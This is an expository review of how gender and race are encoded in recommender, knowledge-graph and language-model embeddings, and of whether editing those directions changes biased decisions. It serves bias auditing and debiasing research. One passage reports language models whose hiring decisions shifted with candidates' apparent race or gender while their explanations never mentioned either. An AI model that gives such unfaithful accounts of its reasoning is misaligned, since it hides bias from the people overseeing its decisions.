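Some association between genre and gender is expected in this kind of model. Let μ_F and μ_M be the mean vectors of women and men, and let p be a podcast's vector. If the model scores a podcast for a user by their inner product, then

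average score for women − average score for men = (μ_F − μ_M) · p

A podcast that women play more than men should score higher for women, so its vector should have a positive inner product with the centroid difference. In such a recommender, the centroid difference is the right direction for testing whether the model favours a podcast for one group on average, but it does not show why the averages differ. Women and men have different listening histories, and the model would respond to those even if it had no information about gender.

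### Users have no natural counterparts

Unlike "she", a listener has no counterpart who differs only in gender, because each listener's vector also reflects age, location, taste and habit.

Beattie and colleagues suggest creating counterfactual users by changing the gender input and recomputing their vectors. This would work only for a model that takes gender as an input. It would also miss any gender information the model learns from users' listening, because it measures only the effect of that input.

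Without pairs, the researchers relied mainly on the centroid difference and on support-vector machines trained with three sets of users:

- a random sample of 6,000 women and 6,000 men
- the 2,500 women and 2,500 men whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity with their own side of the centroid difference
- the 200 women and 200 men with the highest similarity

They called the users in the second and third sets the "most biased". They also computed a pair-PCA direction from 1,000 random pairs of one woman and one man, but this approach fails for the reasons given earlier.

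### Three checks on a direction

The researchers propose that a direction should pass three significance tests before anyone uses it:

1. Women and men have different cosine similarities with the direction.
2. The users' similarities with the direction differ from their similarities with a random vector.
3. The users' similarities with the direction differ from those of random vectors with the same direction.

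After correcting for the number of tests, they required a p-value below 0.0033. Every direction passed except random-pair PCA, which failed the third test.

Passing the first test is weak evidence when the sample is this large. With 9,500 users in each group, a difference of about 0.043 standard deviations is enough to pass, and a cut-off based on such a difference would classify only 51% of users correctly. The random-pair direction passed even though it was almost perpendicular to the centroid difference.

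Meaningless labels can pass a significance test if an audit computes the direction and tests it on the same users. Suppose an auditor assigns users to two groups by coin toss, and the embedding coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The group means will typically differ by about √d standard errors along the line between them, where d is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions that is 10 standard errors, far beyond any usual threshold. A stronger check would test the direction on new users or compare the result with those for directions computed from shuffled labels.

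### How far the directions agree

The table gives the cosines between the directions in each version of the model. "SVM" stands for support-vector machine.

| Directions compared | Gender used as input | Gender not used |
|---|---|---|
| SVM on random users, centroid difference | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| SVM on 5,000 most biased, centroid difference | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| SVM on 400 most biased, centroid difference | 0.98 | 0.38 |
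| SVM on 400 most biased, SVM on random users | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Random-pair PCA, centroid difference | 0.03 | 0.06 |

For the random sample, the support-vector and centroid directions are 38 degrees apart with gender as an input and 27 degrees apart without it. These angles are fairly small for a high-dimensional space, but the two directions can still give different results for particular podcasts.

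The cosine of 0.98 for the 400 most biased users is weak evidence that the two methods agree. The researchers chose those users because they were far apart along the centroid difference, so a classifier that separates them is likely to have a similar direction. For the same reason, the classifier's perfect accuracy on its training users does not confirm the researchers' conclusion that the centroids capture gender accurately.

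Without gender as an input, the cosine between the classifier's direction and the centroid difference falls to 0.38 for these 400 users, an angle of 68 degrees. Beattie and colleagues used the same people in both versions, and the users' vectors still varied mostly along the centroid difference, which had a cosine of 0.91 with their first principal component. The classifier was right for 95.9% of training users but only 73.6% of test users, which suggests that it had fitted peculiarities of a small sample. With 5,000 users, test accuracy was 81.5% and the cosine between the classifier's direction and the centroid difference was 0.89.

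### Did dropping gender reduce the association?

The study scores a genre by averaging the cosine similarity between each of the genre's podcasts and a direction. A positive score means an association with women. The effect size is the difference between the two genres' scores, divided by the standard deviation across all podcasts in both genres. Each cell gives the result with gender as an input, then the result without it.

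| Direction | True crime | Sports | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on random users | 0.132 → 0.182 | −0.142 → −0.141 | 1.69 → 1.77 |
| SVM on 5,000 most biased | 0.137 → 0.131 | −0.234 → −0.187 | 1.81 → 1.76 |
| SVM on 400 most biased | 0.118 → 0.115 | −0.239 → −0.062 | 1.79 → 1.34 |
| Centroid difference | 0.138 → 0.129 | −0.234 → −0.209 | 1.81 → 1.78 |
| Random-pair PCA | 0.012 → 0.054 | −0.061 → −0.151 | 0.49 → 1.43 |

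The choice of direction changes the finding. Dropping gender made true crime's association with women 38% stronger when measured along the support-vector direction from random users, but 7% weaker when measured along the centroid difference.

Beattie and colleagues suggest that true crime may relate to individual women in a more nuanced way than centroid-based directions fully capture. They also say that the support-vector direction may underestimate bias, or that the other directions may overestimate it.

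A simpler possibility is that cosines aren't comparable between the two versions of the model, which were trained separately and so have different embedding spaces. Rotating a space would leave all cosines unchanged, but the podcasts may be more spread out in one space, or lie further to one side of zero, so that a cosine of 0.13 doesn't mean the same thing in both. The effect size partly corrects for this, and on that scale both directions show little change. The study also compares only one model of each kind. Retraining each several times from different random starting points would show whether a change of 0.05 is larger than the usual variation.

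Without gender as an input, the random-pair direction has an effect size of 1.43, higher than that of the classifier trained on 400 users, although the random-pair direction failed its significance check. A large effect size does not show that a direction represents gender, because sports and true crime podcasts differ in much more than the gender of their listeners, and a direction that reflects some other difference in taste can also separate them.

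A second measure adds up the WEAT scores of a genre's podcasts, with users' vectors in place of the attribute words. When the researchers dropped gender, the total for true crime fell from 90.93 to 73.98, and the total for sports moved from −521.34 to −406.59. They concluded that sports podcasts have a much stronger gender association, but a total also depends on the number of podcasts. The study's precision and recall figures imply that there were about 3.4 times as many sports podcasts as true crime ones. Before gender was dropped, the sports total was about 5.7 times the size of the true crime total, but the association per podcast was only about 1.7 times as strong.

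The totals also depend on the distance between the two groups of users, because a WEAT score is an inner product with g, the difference between the groups' average normalised vectors. If g points nearly the same way as the centroid difference, the totals imply that g became about 13% shorter when gender was dropped. That shortening would account for most of the 19% fall in the true crime total. The same podcasts therefore show a 38% increase, a 7% decrease or a 19% decrease, depending on the measure.

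### Applying user classifiers to podcasts

The support-vector machine trained on random users identified gender correctly for 99.3% of test users when gender was an input to the model, which is unsurprising. Without that input, accuracy was still about 82–83%, so listening and the remaining user features contain much of the same information.

The podcast vectors also contain information about gender. In another test, the researchers averaged the vectors of three top podcasts from each user's listening history and trained a classifier on these averages. It predicted the user's gender with 83.2% accuracy when the vectors came from the model with gender, and 82.9% when they came from the model without it. Another team that received only podcast vectors and listening histories could therefore infer gender about as well with either model's vectors.

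The researchers then applied the classifiers trained on users directly to podcasts and compared the predicted label with the podcast's actual audience. These are the results for the classifier trained on random users:

| Audience | Labelled female, gender used | Labelled female, gender not used |
|---|---|---|
| 80–90% male | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| 70–80% male | 13.2% | 25.3% |
| 60–70% male | 28.5% | 48.4% |
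| 50–60% male | 47.6% | 69.7% |
| 50–60% female | 70.8% | 86.7% |
| 60–70% female | 86.5% | 94.9% |
| 70–80% female | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| 80–90% female | 98.5% | 99.7% |

The labels follow the audience closely in both versions, which is good evidence that a direction learned from users also orders podcasts by who listens to them.

Dropping gender made the labels more accurate for podcasts with mostly female audiences and less accurate for those with mostly male ones. Beattie and colleagues therefore hypothesised that the embedding may represent "male and not male" instead of male and female. They noted that testing this would require non-binary data.

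A shift in the cut-off would produce the same pattern. Suppose the classifier's scores for each audience group are normally distributed with the same spread. The distance from a group's average to the cut-off can then be calculated from the share labelled female. With gender as an input, podcasts with a 60–70% male audience average 0.57 standard deviations on the male side, and those with a 60–70% female audience average 1.10 on the female side, a gap of 1.67. Without gender, the distances are 0.04 and 1.64, a gap of 1.68. The gap is almost unchanged for audiences of 50–60% (0.61 and 0.60) and 70–80% (2.78 in both cases).

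Dropping gender therefore seems to have moved most podcasts about half a standard deviation towards the female side without bringing the groups closer together. The classifier's cut-off came from users, so it may not be a sensible midpoint for podcasts. The data do not rule out an axis from male to not-male, but they give no particular reason to assume one.

The Spotify audit covers one proprietary system, one medium with strongly gendered listening, and users labelled as female or male. Beattie's (2023) dissertation, *Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Algorithms*, extends the approach to user age as a non-binary attribute and examines how retraining can reinforce the associations. More importantly, the Spotify study does not measure any outcome for listeners. The researchers are concerned that a recommender could push people towards gendered listening they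 would not otherwise choose, but they leave the analysis of ranked recommendations to future work.

### Moving people in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as a person, the relation "has profession" and the value "banker". A knowledge graph embedding gives every entity and relation a vector, trained so that true triples score higher than false ones. In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) studied two knowledge graphs, Wikidata and part of Freebase.

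Distances between vectors can mislead here because the model doesn't compare a person with a profession directly. In the TransE model, as the study uses it, the score for a profession is

(person + relation) · profession

An audit has to use the model's own scoring rule, because a person's vector can lie closer to "nurse" than to "doctor" while the sum of that vector and the "has profession" vector lies closer to "doctor".

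Fisher and colleagues first tried comparing matched people, subtracting Michelle Obama's score for each profession from Barack Obama's, and Melania Trump's from Donald Trump's. The two resulting lists of the 20 most "male" professions shared only three entries, all in zoology. In the Obama comparison, "military commander" was among the 20 most "female" professions, although Wikidata listed 1,077 men and no women with that profession. Comparing spouses does not seem to isolate gender the way comparing "she" and "he" does.

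Averaging over many women and men would reduce the noise, but the researchers rejected that too. More men than women in Wikidata are military commanders, so the average would mainly reflect the professions the model has learned for them. The same objection applied to the centroid difference in the example of nurses and surgeons, where most of the difference between women and men came from their jobs.

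Their method instead changes each person's vector and observes the predictions:

1. For one person, subtract the model's score for the gender "female" from its score for "male".
2. Move the person's vector a small step in the direction that increases this difference fastest.
3. Recalculate the person's score for every profession and record the changes.
4. Average the changes over all the people in the graph.

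In Wikidata, "banker" and "engineer" were among the 20 professions that gained most from a step towards "male", and "nurse" and "homekeeper" were among the 20 that gained most from a step towards "female". Both lists also included professions that are gendered by definition, such as "nun".

Although the method treats each person separately, with TransE it comes down to a single direction. The difference in step 1 is

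(person + gender relation) · (male − female)

where "male" and "female" are the vectors of those two values. It increases fastest along male − female, which is the same for everyone. If the step has size α, a profession's score changes by

α (male − female) · profession

This does not depend on the person either, so averaging over everyone in the graph has no effect, and the bias score is an inner product with one vector. The same is true of ComplEx, the other model in the study, which multiplies complex-valued vectors. Its score is also linear in the person's vector, so everyone again moves by the same amount, although the relations' vectors affect the result.

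This direction has a different origin from those in the Spotify study. The model predicts gender by comparing a person's scores for "male" and "female", so male − female is the weight vector of its gender classifier. Moving along this direction shows how profession predictions change when the model scores someone as more likely to be male, but it doesn't show that the model uses gender to predict professions. For example, if the model predicts gender partly from military service, a step towards "male" may also be a step towards military service.

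The scores generally followed the numbers of women and men in each profession, with some exceptions. In Wikidata, priests included more men and fewer women than bankers did, but "banker" scored higher on the male side (0.121 against 0.089). The researchers also compared ethnicities and found that "publisher" leaned towards "Jewish" over "African American", although the graph contained fewer Jewish publishers (16) than African American ones (18). They presented this as a bias that simple counts would miss. However, Wikidata labelled only 1,588 people as Jewish and 16,280 as African American. The proportion of publishers was therefore about nine times higher among people labelled Jewish, which agrees with the direction of the embedding's score.

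*Diversity matters* (2023) builds on this work, using the same measure to study how robust bias scores are in Wikidata. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey, reports evidence that embeddings reproduce or amplify the social biases of the graphs they come from.

### Inferring gender from user vectors

Attribute inference is also a privacy problem because companies frequently share user and item embeddings with outside service providers, as Beková and Alves (2026) point out in *Encoded but Exposed*. Much of the research uses MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings that includes each user's gender, age and occupation.

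Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRACT*, trained user vectors on the ratings alone. A logistic classifier then predicted gender correctly for 73% of a balanced sample, so the leak does not depend on Spotify's data or on podcasts. They tried two ways of removing gender:

- After training, they projected out a classifier direction and repeated this for ten rounds. Accuracy fell to 54%, and the typical error in predicted ratings rose from 0.88 to 0.93.
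- During training, they penalised the distance between the mean vectors of women and men. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell to 58% and the error rose to 0.96.

The penalty probably narrowed the gap between the means without closing it, because a linear probe could not have predicted the attribute if the means had become equal. Projecting out the difference between the means after training might have replaced most of the ten rounds, but the study did not test this.

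The researchers used group means on a graph of scientific papers, where the attribute was the conference that published each paper. They shifted the papers' vectors so that every conference had the same mean. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the conference dropped from 55% to 10%, below the 13% baseline. Johansson's analysis predicts accuracy below the baseline when the test examples are also used to compute the edit.

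A related question is whether one gender direction suits users of all ages. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, divided MovieLens users into 14 groups by gender and age. They left out one group at a time, estimated a vector for each gender and each age range from the other groups, and predicted the missing group's mean embedding by adding the vectors for its gender and age range. If these sums matched every group's mean exactly, the difference between the mean embeddings of women and men would be the same at every age.

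The predictions had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true means, and the correct group was the nearest one 94% of the time. The cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, since randomly shuffled attributes still gave cosines between 0.965 and 0.990 in a similar analysis in the 2023 paper, presumably because all the group means share a large component. But the shuffled attributes identified the right group at most 14% of the time, so the retrieval result is good evidence that the gender difference is fairly consistent across ages. This result concerns only averages and may not extend to other attributes. With occupation added, the 2023 analysis had 241 smaller groups and identified the right one only 23% of the time.

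### Removing gender from user vectors

Nonlinear attackers are a more demanding test of removal. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network to infer gender from the user vectors of three recommenders, before and after removing that attribute. It reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for women and for men, so guessing gives 50% even if most users are men. It also held back each user's most recently watched film from training and measured how often that film appeared among the top ten recommendations.

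| Recommender | Gender inferred, before → after | Film in top ten, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | 76.1% → 47.5% | 8.2% → 8.1% |
| LightGCN | 71.3% → 51.2% | 9.1% → 8.7% |
| MultVAE | 72.1% → 53.2% | 9.2% → 9.0% |

LEGO minimises an estimate of the mutual information between user vectors and the attribute, which measures any statistical dependence, linear or not. It also limits how far the vectors can move from their original positions. Unlike a projection, it changes each user's vector individually using that user's label, so a company could not apply the same change to new users whose gender it does not know.

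Removing one attribute also does little to hide another. After Yu and colleagues removed occupation from LightGCN's vectors, the attacker could still infer gender with a balanced accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 71.3% before, even though occupation and gender are related.

### Inferring gender from recommendations alone

An outsider may be able to infer users' sensitive attributes from their recommendations, without access to the vectors. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, trained a knowledge graph model to recommend films, then used a second, smaller model to infer users' gender from their recommendations. With ten recommendations per user, accuracy was 71% on both Yahoo Movies and a small version of MovieLens. With five, it was 70% on Yahoo Movies and 63% on MovieLens. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026)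 reports accuracies of up to 76.4% on a larger MovieLens dataset, 64.8% on the music dataset LastFM-1k, and 67.6% on Cold-Rec.

Men make up about 71% of users in the smaller MovieLens dataset and 72% in the larger one, so on an unbalanced sample, always guessing "male" would be about as accurate as these attacks, or only slightly less. When Hayder ran the attack on randomly chosen films, accuracy fell to 51–53%. That attack was therefore not simply guessing the larger group, so the recommendations carry information about gender.

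This kind of test measures what can be inferred from a system's output, without assuming that gender has a direction in the embedding. It also allows a defence that doesn't change the vectors. When Hayder replaced seven of the ten recommendations with random films, accuracy fell from 71% to 66% on Yahoo Movies and to 57% on MovieLens. By the recommender's own scores, the altered lists kept 55% and 67% of their original quality.

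## Editing a language model along the direction and watching its decisions

Researchers can infer gender from a language model's outputs. When the model's weights are public, they can also change an internal vector while it runs and see whether its decision changes.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors pass through layers (18 in Gemma 2B, 48 in Gemma-3 12B), and each layer adds information computed from the token and those before it. The vectors at each layer are called activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to choose the next word, such as "Yes" or "No" when deciding on a job applicant.

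An edit at one layer affects everything the model computes from that layer. If changing only the component along a gender direction turns a "No" into a "Yes", the decision depends on that component. A probe cannot show this dependence, and neither could the Dutch BERT study. The component may still contain information other than gender, as in the recommender example at the start.

### The hiring experiment

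Karvonen and Marks gave four open models 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changing the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White woman or man. They measured how much the share of candidates the model would interview differed between groups. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

With short prompts, the racial gaps averaged less than 2 percentage points. They grew when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, and reached 12 points in some settings. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. When models explained their decisions, they never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity, so a reader could not have detected the bias from the explanations.

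The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on a separate, synthetic set of decision scenarios with people from each group. At each layer, average the activations over all tokens to get a mean vector for each group.
2. Subtract one group's mean from the other's, divide each coordinate of the result by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Project both group means onto u and call the midpoint b.
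4. When the model reads a résumé, move each activation v to the midpoint:

new v = v − (v · u − b)u

Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender together, at every token and every layer.

Step 2 reduces the influence of coordinates that vary a lot, but it also turns u away from the centroid difference. Suppose the centroid difference is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10. Then u is parallel to (1, 0.1), and the edit leaves 63% of the length of the centroid difference. The group means remain unequal, so the edit does not provide LEACE's guarantee.

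The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in points, averaged over the four instructions with Meta as the company. A negative value means the rate was higher for White candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Gap with names | Gap with colleges | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 75.7% → 75.2% |
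| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 79.9% → 79.8% |

The résumés in the college test had no names but listed membership in an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The same edit reduced the gaps in this test too, although the researchers had not used colleges to compute the direction. This is good evidence that the direction represents more than particular names. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges also differ in prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole original gap.

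The 2.5-point limit given at the start applies to averages over the four instructions, and gaps under single instructions could be larger. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points after the edit. With another, the edited model favoured men by 3.2 points. The average over all four instructions is only 0.7 points in favour of women because the opposite gaps partly cancel.

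### Side effects and the failure of plain removal

An edit that equalizes interview rates between groups can also change how many candidates the model selects overall. In the Meta test, Gemma-3 12B selected 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates for interviews before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Mistral's rates went from 34% for White candidates and 46% for Black candidates to 33% for both, so the edit closed the gap by lowering the rate for Black candidates.

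With the short prompts, the edit changed each model's overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. A developer who checked only those prompts would have missed the 13-point rise for Gemma-3 12B.

Karvonen and Marks also tried plain removal, which sets the projection to zero instead of the midpoint. In preliminary tests, this worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The researchers suggest Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be responsible.

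If the two groups' mean projections are 95 and 105, moving a typical activation to the midpoint changes it by 5. Setting its projection to zero changes it by about 100, which may take it far outside the model's normal range. LEACE avoids this by adding the overall mean back.

### Searching for race through its effect on decisions

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, to judge invented applicants for university places and jobs. The applicants' names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants, unlike the larger models in the hiring experiment, which favoured Black candidates over White ones.

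Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for a subspace that has the same effect on decisions as changing the name:

1. Take a target applicant and a source applicant with different names and qualifications.
2. Give the target the source's name and record the model's decision.
3. Restore the target's own name, but replace the target's component in a trial subspace with the source's.
4. Adjust the subspace until the decisions in step 3 match those in step 2 as often as possible.

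Copying the source's whole decision would often fail because the source has different qualifications, so the search has to find something more specific to the name. For Gemma, the subspace that worked best for reducing bias had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. Decisions matched in up to 85% of cases for admissions and 84% for hiring, compared with about 50% for guessing.

To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all races. They edited only the last token, at one layer. Their BiasScore is the standard deviation of the model's decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) on one set of qualifications across the four races, averaged over all sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100. It ranges from 0 to 50.

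| Test of Gemma 2B | BiasScore | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 → 5.8 | 55% → 60% |
| Hiring | 8.6 → 5.3 | 64% → 67% |
| Hiring, using the admissions subspace | 7.3 → 2.7 | 66% → 70% |
| Admissions, profile written as a list | 9.5 → 3.1 | 41% → 4% |
| Admissions, race stated in the profile | 22.3 → 4.8 | 54% → 74% |

The first two rows, where the subspace came from the same task, show reductions of 58% and 38%. The other three rows are for tests of transfer. The subspace from admissions worked for hiring. But when the researchers rewrote the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists, the edited model rejected almost everyone, so its low score there doesn't mean that it judged applicants fairly.

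When the profile stated the applicant's race, the score fell sharply, but replacing the entire activation with an average gave nearly the same result (5.1). Removing a random 500-dimensional subspace also lowered the score in the transfer to hiring, from 7.3 to 4.0. Some of the improvement there may come from disturbing the model rather than changing its representation of race. Karvonen and Marks report no comparison with a random direction, so the same may be true of their results.

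Deleting the race component worked better than averaging for admissions, with a score of 2.6, but made Gemma reject every job applicant. This agrees with the Gemma-3 result that a typical value is a safer replacement than zero. For Llama, averaging reduced bias in admissions by 32%, but Nguyen and Tan could not reduce its bias in hiring. The Llama subspace also did not transfer usefully.

### Why the results differ

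Part of the difference comes from how bias is measured. Suppose a model would interview ten of 100 applicants only if they had a Black-associated name, and ten others only if they had a White-associated name. Karvonen and Marks measured the gap in interview rates, which would be zero here, while BiasScore would count all 20 applicants whose outcome depended on the name.

In Nguyen and Tan's hiring results, the largest gap in acceptance rates between any two races fell from 7.5 to 1.5 points, a reduction of 80%, while BiasScore fell by only 38%. In admissions, the gap fell by 57%, about as much as BiasScore. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the contrast for hiring but little of it for admissions.

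*DSO* (2025) finds the same problem with gender and occupations. Existing steering methods reduce the overall stereotype gap but often increase the average bias within individual occupations. If a model hired only men as doctors and only men as nurses, its stereotypical bias for doctors and its anti-stereotypical bias for nurses would cancel in the overall gap.

The location of the edit probably matters too. Nguyen and Tan's edit does not change the tokens of the name, so later layers can still get information about race from them. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, so no unedited copy of that information remained along their direction.

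The two methods also differed in how closely they could fit a particular prompt. Karvonen and Marks used one average difference per attribute at each layer, taken from many kinds of scenario. Nguyen and Tan used a single template for each task to choose a 500-dimensional subspace out of 2,048 dimensions, which involves about 774,000 free parameters. A subspace fitted this way may work only with that template. Model size is another possible reason, since the models in the hiring experiment had 12 to 27 billion parameters instead of 2 or 3 billion. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

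### A changed decision does not mean the attribute is gone

In the hiring experiment, editing along two directions was enough to remove most of the average gap in interview decisions. The models may still represent race or gender, and Karvonen and Marks did not aim to remove those representations.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compares two ways of changing the gender encoded in Llama-2-7B's activations. Adding a gender vector made the model prefer words of the target gender over words of the original gender in 92.6% of cases, but new probes could then identify the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. The paper's own method, which reconstructs each activation with the other gender, changed the preference in 99.2% of cases and lowered the probes' accuracy to 63.3%. It also made profession harder to predict, by 6.7 points.

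Adding a vector can make the original gender easier to identify if the edit overshoots. Suppose the two groups have mean projections of −1 and 1, and the edit moves each group by 4 towards the other. The means are then 3 and −3, so the groups have swapped sides and are three times as far apart, and a new probe can separate them more easily.

The results for one decision are also a poor guide to others. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or White applicant. The model showed no racial gap in its approvals, although it had a 10-point gap in the hiring experiment.

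The average difference between the paired activations nevertheless grew through most of the layers. Adding it to the activations of approved White applicants at a sensitive middle layer reversed nearly all the approvals. Subtracting it from the activations of approved Black applicants had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, subtracting it had the larger effect.

These edits were 5 to 40 times the average difference between the paired applications. Amplifying the direction can change mortgage decisions, which is a possible weakness if someone tampers with the model. But this does not show that the direction influenced the original decisions, which were equal for the two groups.

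### Readable information that a model barely uses

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added an instruction to sign off with a common female or male name. A linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B identified the gender of the name with 71.7% accuracy. The name had no significant effect on the length or complexity of a model's response. The prompt's style had a clear effect. Hedges such as "maybe" and tag questions such as "isn't it?" led to simpler writing.

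This is weaker evidence than it appears that a model holds information it does not use. Judging by a footnote, the writing results came from GPT-4, so the probe was probably trained on a different model from the one that produced the writing. The study also measured style rather than decisions, and its activation swaps tested the effect of the prompt's style, not of the name. The same common names recurred throughout the data, so the probe may have learned to recognise particular names instead of gender.

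*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examines how Mistral-7B represents 169 demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18–29, and whether it uses those representations. It compares the distances between the model's activations for these groups with the differences between the groups' answers in Pew surveys. In the best cases, the two have a rank correlation of about 0.6. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt moves the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of its prediction error.

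Robbani also transplanted activations from one identity to another. A closer match between the model's internal distances and the surveys did not mean a clearer effect on its answers. The clearest effect appeared for a type of group that matched relatively poorly, and for the type that matched best, no single layer had an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

An edit can fail because the researchers chose the wrong direction, even if the model uses the attribute. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes on the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answers. If a probe's direction has no effect there, the probe has found the wrong direction. The "liars" in the title are probes trained without regularisation, the kind of penalty on weights that ridge regression uses.

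### When mean differences steer unreliably

The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied the use of the centroid difference to change a model's behaviour. Braun used 36 sets of questions about the behaviour of AI assistants, such as whether they prefer $10 now to $100 in a week. For each set, Braun recorded the activations of Llama 2 7B for 250 questions, each paired once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the answer that did not. Braun used the average difference between the two sets of activations as the steering vector and added it to the activations for 500 new questions.

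The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the questions, the edit made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

Steering worked best for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose each difference is scaled to length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is r. With many examples, their mean has a length of about √r, and its average cosine with the individual differences is also about √r. This cosine is 0.71 when r is 0.5, but only 0.32 when r is 0.1. When the differences point in different directions, the steering vector is therefore shorter and a poor match for most examples. The shorter length could explain weak effects, but not why so many answers moved the wrong way.

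The same reasoning applies to moving activations to a midpoint. If the Black and White versions of a résumé differ by d, editing one layer along u leaves a difference of d − (d · u)u. When the cosine between d and u is 0.5, 87% of d's length remains. The edit can still equalise the decisions if they depend mainly on the part of the difference along u. Calculating these cosines before an edit would be a quick check, although Braun did not test it on race or gender.

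Steering also worked better when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the mean difference. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the answers overlapped along this direction, but a linear discriminant still separated them completely. This is only weak evidence of a better direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used for fitting, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates.

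Braun also computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt, some with added instructions or examples. For the same behaviour, the cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost perpendicular. Their average effects were still similar, and no type of prompt was clearly best. A successful edit therefore does not identify a unique direction for the behaviour. In a shorter paper on the same work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) conclude that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction.
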